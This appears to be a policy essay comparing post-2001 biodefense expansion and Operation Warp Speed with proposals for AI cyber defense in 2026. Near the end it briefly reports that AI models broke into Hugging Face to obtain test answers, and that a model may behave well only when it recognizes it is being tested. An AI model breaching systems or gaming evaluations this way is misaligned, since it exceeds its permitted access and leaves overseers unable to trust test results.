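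Scientists who develop these products need laboratories that can safely contain the germs. Biosafety level 3 is for germs such as anthrax, which can kill people who breathe them in, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that the number of level 3 laboratories registered to work with the most tightly regulated germs and toxins rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Part of the early rise may reflect new registration rules rather than new construction. Nobody knew how many unregistered level 3 laboratories there were. The country had seven working level 4 laboratories and was expected to have 13.

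GAO warned that no agency was in charge of this growth. Each agency had built what it thought it needed and could get money for, so nobody could judge the total risk or whether the country already had more laboratories than it could run safely. Regulators might also miss accidents. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a serious bacterial disease, while cleaning a test chamber. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later and noticed nothing. Doctors identified the disease in April, but the university failed to report it for a year, until an outside watchdog group came across the case by chance.

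The growth in biodefense became more troubling in February 2010, when the Justice Department formally concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had carried out the anthrax letter attacks alone. Ivins had died of a drug overdose in July 2008, so no jury weighed the evidence. In *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), a National Academies panel that reviewed the science at the FBI's request reported genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask in Ivins's laboratory, but explained that these did not rule out other sources. The panel made no finding about guilt. The Justice Department replied that its case had always rested on the whole investigation, not on science alone.

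If the FBI was right, a program meant to protect Americans from anthrax gave the attacker his spores, skills and equipment. The government responded by creating many more labs of the same kind. GAO pointed out that the risk from insiders may grow as more scientists gain this expertise. Better record-keeping can't fully solve the problem, because bacteria multiply. A thief could grow a large supply from a sample too small for anyone to notice it was gone, or take a larger sample and hide the loss by adding water to the flask.

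Defenders of the laboratories reasonably replied that even if Ivins was guilty, he was one rogue insider in about 60 years, during which several thousand people had the same opportunity. Researchers can't make vaccines without handling the germs, and a Defense Department advisory board concluded that a determined enemy could get dangerous germs elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) warned that strict licensing and limits on construction could slow the search for treatments. The virologist Peter Palese told The Scientist, "We are oversighted enough." But the 60-year record is less reassuring than it sounds, because there were far fewer such laboratories for most of that time and the record doesn't cover accidents.

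### Restraint on people and access

Congress did impose restraint after the attacks, mostly by limiting who had access to dangerous materials. The Patriot Act made it a crime for certain people, including some foreigners and people with criminal records, to receive or transport the most dangerous germs and toxins. A 2002 law required laboratories to register to possess these germs and toxins, not just to transfer them, and required everyone with access to pass an FBI check. Neither law capped the number of laboratories that could hold them.

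The TSA also planned a system called CAPPS II that would check each passenger against government and commercial databases and assign a risk score. It dropped the plan in 2004 after privacy objections, but the replacement system still compared passengers' names with terrorist watch lists.

Personnel checks can fail badly. Ivins kept his security clearance and passed a polygraph test about the letters. In November 2007 the Army barred him from its high-containment laboratories, yet at the same time certified him under a program meant to confirm that workers in those laboratories were reliable.

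Firmer limits on the research itself came much later, after accidents. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps regulate other laboratories, accidentally exposed its own workers to anthrax and shipped a dangerous bird flu virus. According to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, the GAO again called for a national strategy. From that October until December 2017, the White House paused federal funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. The pause fits the contrast with Sputnik, because the government was not racing an enemy and could tell its own grantees to stop.

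### Does a shock empower whoever has a plan?

Some writers on AI policy think the most useful precedent from this period is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Before September 11, they argue, several factions in the Bush administration disagreed about foreign policy and none was dominant. One faction, close to the think tank Project for the New American Century, had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the late 1990s. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they made it easier to argue that hostile states with weapons of mass destruction were an intolerable danger. Officials decided to invade first and then persuaded the public. They were wrong about the weapons and managed the occupation badly.

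These writers think an AI disaster could likewise lead to policies only loosely related to it. If a terrorist used AI to kill many people, for example, the people who gain influence over policy might be those who mainly fear that AI will escape human control. The writers want this group to have careful plans ready, partly because a badly executed response could discredit its supporters, as the Iraq War did.

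Airport screening supports part of the argument. The hijackers used knives they had carried into the cabin, not bombs in their luggage, but Congress ordered scanners for checked bags. A presidential commission had already backed that idea after an airliner exploded near New York in 1996. But the Senate passed its aviation security bill 100 to 0, so no faction had to defeat another for this to happen.

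Total Information Awareness fits the theory less well. Its backers had a plan, money and a national shock in their favor, but they still lost the program in two years, once enough legislators disliked it. The phone program lasted longer, probably because few people knew about it. The biodefense boom fits the theory least well, since the GAO found no overall plan behind it. After a big enough scare, anyone with a plausible project may be able to get funding.

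Holding office may matter more than having a plan. Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, who led the push for war in Iraq, were already vice president and defense secretary when the attacks came. The State Department had prepared detailed plans for postwar Iraq, but the Pentagon largely ignored them. In 2026 the administration had already chosen to promote defensive AI through the June order and Gold Eagle. A disaster caused by misuse would probably help it expand those efforts before it helped people outside government who wanted a slowdown. But the administration also forced Fable 5 off the market that June, so it might also accept restraint.

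### Warnings, and the risks of defensive AI

Others focus on the warnings that officials missed. Jen Easterly, who led the federal cyber defense agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, compared the AI incidents of 2026 to the summer of 2001, when CIA director George Tenet said the system was "blinking red". In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she proposed a council of AI companies and intelligence officials that would meet weekly to study incidents and near misses. It would report to one senior White House official with the power to order tests or an emergency response.

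Acting on warnings is harder than it looks in hindsight, because most of the threats they describe never happen. After the attacks, top officials received a daily list of thousands of possible threats. Mueller and Stewart cite Tenet's later remark that anyone who believed even half of it could go mad. Easterly's council would need a good way to dismiss false alarms as well as collect warnings.

Philip Zelikow, who directed the staff of the September 11 commission, compares defensive AI research to work in biodefense laboratories. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) calls on the United States and its allies to study what the worst people could do with the most advanced AI, and to build countermeasures. Zelikow and his colleagues expect this to require dangerous work with frontier models under suitable safeguards, much as vaccine researchers need level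 3 and level 4 biosafety laboratories.

The Hugging Face breach shows how such work can go wrong, since it began as a test of hacking skill, which developers need to measure to guard against it. Defensive AI has one advantage over biodefense, because attackers can no longer use a software flaw against people who have installed the patch, while a germ in a freezer stays dangerous. But the model that found the flaw can find others. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organizations. Each may have had a good reason to want it, as each agency did when it built a laboratory, but someone still has to judge the risk of all of them having it.

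## Operation Warp Speed, 2020: how the vaccine program worked and whether AI defense can copy it

Project BioShield relied on one small company for its new anthrax vaccine and got no doses. In 2020 the government needed a vaccine much more urgently and backed six companies at once. The White House announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, on May 15, when Covid-19 had killed more than 80,000 Americans. The goal was to produce 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021.

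A new vaccine usually takes at least ten years to develop, according to *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues. Warp Speed's planners modeled it on the Manhattan Project, which had built full-size plants for three ways of enriching uranium before anyone had finished testing the methods. Like that project, Warp Speed had two leaders. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, ran the science, and General Gustave Perna ran operations.

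### How the program saved time

Officials chose two vaccines from each of three technologies. All six train the immune system to recognize the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for the patient's cells to make the protein. Janssen and AstraZeneca put instructions for the protein inside an altered cold virus that can't reproduce, and Novavax and Sanofi used the protein itself. Only the protein method had already been used in a licensed vaccine, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

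Companies normally test a vaccine in stages and wait for the results of one before paying for the next. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, usually fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 looks for early signs that the vaccine works, and phase 3 measures protection in thousands of volunteers. In 2020 companies combined phases or ran them at the same time, and did some animal studies alongside the human trials. But GAO found every company still collected safety data from a small group before starting a large trial. The overlap mostly put money at risk, because a company could no longer stop spending before the later stages if a vaccine did poorly in early tests.

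Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, they would have had to throw the doses away.

The government made this risk bearable for companies by agreeing to buy doses in advance. In past outbreaks, the disease had sometimes disappeared while a vaccine was still in development, leaving companies with little return on their investment, as Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022) points out. The table shows the first production order for each vaccine, from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), and the date the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first authorized the vaccine.

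| Company | Technology | Price of first 100 million doses | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | Altered cold virus | $1 billion | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Altered cold virus | $1.2 billion | None |
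| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | None |

Pfizer took no federal money for development, and the government owed it nothing until the FDA had authorized the vaccine and the doses arrived. The other five companies received help with development and payments as they reached milestones. Moderna, for example, got $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work. Officials told GAO that this funding gave them access to the companies' factories, where they could see production problems for themselves, but they could not do the same at Pfizer's.

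Paying a company only if it succeeds and covering its costs regardless both have drawbacks. Suppose a company must spend $1 billion for a 10 percent chance of success. If the government pays only for success, it has to offer at least $10 billion for the company to break even on average, whereas a grant to cover the costs would be $1 billion. But a company that gets its money either way has less reason to finish the job. Warp Speed used both methods, which is sensible when delay would do more harm than wasted money.

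The armed forces and other agencies dealt with practical obstacles. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and the State Department sped up visas for engineers who had to install foreign equipment. Some materials that had arrived within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. By December 2020 officials had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to put 18 of the companies' supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders.

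### Why back six vaccines?

If each vaccine has a 30 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail. That is 51 percent for two vaccines (1 − 0.7²) and about 88 percent for six (1 − 0.7⁶).

In reality, vaccines share causes of failure. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a technology works against this virus, and if it does, each vaccine that uses it has a 60 percent chance of working. Each vaccine still has a 30 percent chance overall. But with six vaccines on one technology, the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁶), just under 50 percent, and adding more would never raise it above 50. With two vaccines on each of three technologies, as in Warp Speed, each pair has a 42 percent chance of producing at least one success, and the chance across all three pairs is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80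 percent.

D'Souza and colleagues work through a more realistic case, using Athey and colleagues' estimates for the leading vaccines of 2020. The four most promising each had a 28.8 percent chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 74.3 percent, but three of them used the same older technology, which lowered it to 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 65.8 percent, even though that vaccine's own chance of success was only 21.6 percent.

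### Results and a slow start

Pfizer randomly assigned 43,548 people to get two doses of either its vaccine or a placebo. Among those with no earlier infection, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group caught Covid-19 a week or more after the second dose. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Moderna's trial had 30,420 volunteers, with 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94.1 percent, according to the review *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. Americans outside the trials began getting shots on December 14, 2020, seven months after the White House announced the program.

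Most accounts put the program's cost at about $18 billion. GAO counted at least $20 billion in commitments by March 2021, and some program officials have suggested $26 billion to $30 billion. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the country $26 billion a day, only slightly less than the highest of these figures. They also cite an estimate by Steele and colleagues that the program's vaccines prevented 235,000 American deaths in their first ten months.

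The program doesn't deserve all the credit. Pfizer developed the first vaccine without the program's money, although the company had a guaranteed buyer. The science was also much older than the program. DARPA awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million for work on mRNA in 2013. Marginal Revolution stresses that Warp Speed made no scientific discoveries but scaled up things people already knew how to do, such as running trials and making vials. Officials were also lucky, since they couldn't have known that the two mRNA vaccines would do so well.

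Delivery was slower than promised. At the announcement in May, Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury called too optimistic "by an order of magnitude". By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna were due to provide by the end of March. States often didn't know how many doses they would get or when. GAO had urged the health department in September 2020 to set a date for a national distribution plan. By late March health workers had given about 148 million doses, so the early problems delayed vaccination by weeks, while thousands of Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day.

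### When can another program copy it?

D'Souza and colleagues would reserve a program like this for urgent problems of national importance that need unusual coordination. It should have a concrete technical goal that the ordinary market can't reach in time. Covid-19 vaccines easily met the last condition. The capacity to make one person's full course early in the pandemic was worth about $5,800 to the world, while the United States paid at most $40 per course.

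The technology also has to be at the right stage. NASA and the Defense Department rate technologies on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (already in use). A Federation of American Scientists memo, summarized in Robertson (2023), *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over*, recommends a level of at least 5. Before the pandemic, mRNA vaccines were arguably at 6 or 7. During the Second World War, a crash program produced a flu vaccine in under two years because scientists had been doing the preparatory research since the 1930s. Similar programs against anthrax and other less familiar germs failed.

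A clear goal also helps with payment. The FDA told companies what evidence it would accept, so the government could write contracts that paid for success, and both sides knew who would buy the doses. D'Souza and colleagues doubt that this is possible when nobody can yet describe the product in detail.

Few problems meet every condition. President Biden's Cancer Moonshot, for example, had a budget of $1.8 billion over seven years, and cancer research may do better by trying ideas one after another and learning from each. Robertson notes that agencies can still borrow individual parts of the method, such as the promise to buy.

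### The AI proposals

In *Beyond Glasswing*, policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call for an Operation Warp Speed for cyber defense, the closest AI counterpart to the vaccine program. They compare managed access, as in Project Glasswing, to a Covid lockdown. Managed access gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers get equally good models, but it helps little if defenders don't use that time. China kept the virus out for two years with strict controls, but many of its old people were still unvaccinated when the controls ended, and a wave of deaths followed.

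The first step in their program is triage, which means deciding whom to help first. They would start with services such as power and water, where a failure does immediate harm, and with widely shared software, where one repair protects many users. The next step is translation, which means turning a general AI model into a tool that a water utility can use. National laboratories could supply digital copies of control systems so that developers could test the tools without risking a real plant. The government could pay for this work directly or promise to buy tools that meet a set standard. The last step is distribution, which would send engineers to work alongside the staff of hospitals and utilities.

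Ee and Kraprayoon admit that managed access delays useful products, makes developers' claims hard to check, and creates a gap between organizations that have the best AI and those that don't.

*Operation Patchlight* (2025), published by the think tank Institute for Progress eight months before Glasswing, proposes spending $2.4 billion over three years. Of this, $1.4 billion would go to finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, the freely available code inside most commercial programs. The other $1 billion would buy AI tools for people who defend critical infrastructure. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap AI for five years. Gold Eagle does some of the same coordination but has no comparable budget.

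Warp Speed can also be used to argue for building all AI faster. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye called for a federal push to build an AI system that could do ten years of AI research in one. The government would set definitions and tests, coordinate computing power, fund some research, and protect the work from spies. Laye was certain that the effort would succeed within a year.

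His proposal fails the market test because AI companies were already spending enormous sums to build such systems, so the government had no missing buyer to replace. His argument about espionage is stronger, because when a foreign government steals a company's model, the company bears only part of the damage. That is a reason for the government to pay for security, but not for faster development.

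### How well does the comparison fit?

Unlike a Covid-19 vaccine, AI that finds software flaws can be used for attack as well as defense. Ee and Kraprayoon would limit access to the most dangerous abilities and develop those that mainly help defenders, such as writing patches and keeping track of a network's equipment. In a separate essay, the Institute for Progress argues that defenders can use new AI in cybersecurity as quickly as attackers can, so speeding up defense may be enough. It is less hopeful about biology, where an engineered virus could spread faster than anyone could deploy a defense, so it also wants to restrict access to the means of making such a virus.

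The argument about cybersecurity is strongest for organizations that patch their software quickly. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what flaw a patch fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A faster supply of patches could therefore leave slow organizations worse off.

Hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to the Institute for Progress. Managed access probably can't give them that much time. Ee and Kraprayoon estimated in June 2026 that models anyone can download were about eight months behind the best ones. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). With gaps that short, attackers could download a model as skilled as the restricted one long before a typical hospital had finished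 patching.

Simply giving a hospital access to a model won't change this, since someone has to check that a patch doesn't break anything. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers. The Institute for Progress wants an AI assistant that would write the paperwork and suggest the changes a network needs before it can take a patch. Both ideas are plausible, but patching is harder to standardize than vaccination, because each hospital has its own mix of old machines, while health workers could give the same dose to almost any adult.

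If thousands of defenders relied on one company's model, they would all miss the same flaws, just as six vaccines based on one technology could all have failed together. A program that followed Warp Speed's logic would pay for tools built on several different models, including some that did slightly worse in tests.

Vaccine trials also had a simple measure of success, the number of people in each group who got sick. In Pfizer's trial, that was 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Cyber defense has only partial equivalents. An engineer can check whether a patch stops an attack that worked yesterday, and an agency can count how many hospitals have installed the patch, but no test can show that a large program has no flaws left. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment, which is whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. A model may behave well only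 because it recognizes that it is being tested, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so to get the answers to a test. A contract that paid for "aligned AI" on delivery would therefore have no comparable way to confirm delivery, though the government could still pay for alignment research whether or not it succeeded.

This makes patching the better candidate for a crash program, though perhaps not one like Warp Speed. Models can already find and fix flaws, so the hard part is getting the repairs into every network. D'Souza and colleagues classify that kind of job as an infrastructure mission. Their example is the work before 2000 to stop computers from misreading the new year's date, and they put its cost at $183 billion in 2023 dollars. Most of that money came from businesses, which had a fixed deadline and expected their own systems to fail if they missed it. Patchlight's $2.4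 billion looks small by comparison, and a hospital that has never had a serious attack has no such deadline.

### After the emergency

Warp Speed lasted less than a year. The Biden administration dropped the name in January 2021, and Slaoui left in February. D'Souza and colleagues write that the work soon returned to ordinary bureaucratic procedure and that the government struggled to respond to new variants of the virus. They think this is typical, because people can't keep up the exceptions they make in an emergency for long. A similar return to ordinary procedure would be a serious weakness in cyber defense, where each new AI model may find flaws that the last one missed.

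Federal preparation for pandemics was weak before Covid-19 and stayed weak afterward. Congress had created an emergency health fund in 1983, but it put no money in after fiscal 1999, and the fund was empty when Covid-19 arrived. After the pandemic, the health department unit that took over Warp Speed's logistics was short of money. A White House office for pandemic preparedness opened in 2023 without control over other agencies' budgets. That year the government also began Project NextGen, a $5 billion program for better Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, but it mostly used ordinary research awards and didn't promise to buy the resulting products.

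In August 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects belonged to BARDA, the federal agency that had paid for Moderna's trials in 2020. Kennedy said the vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu. Many scientists objected that mRNA vaccines had prevented large numbers of deaths and were the fastest kind to adapt to a new virus.
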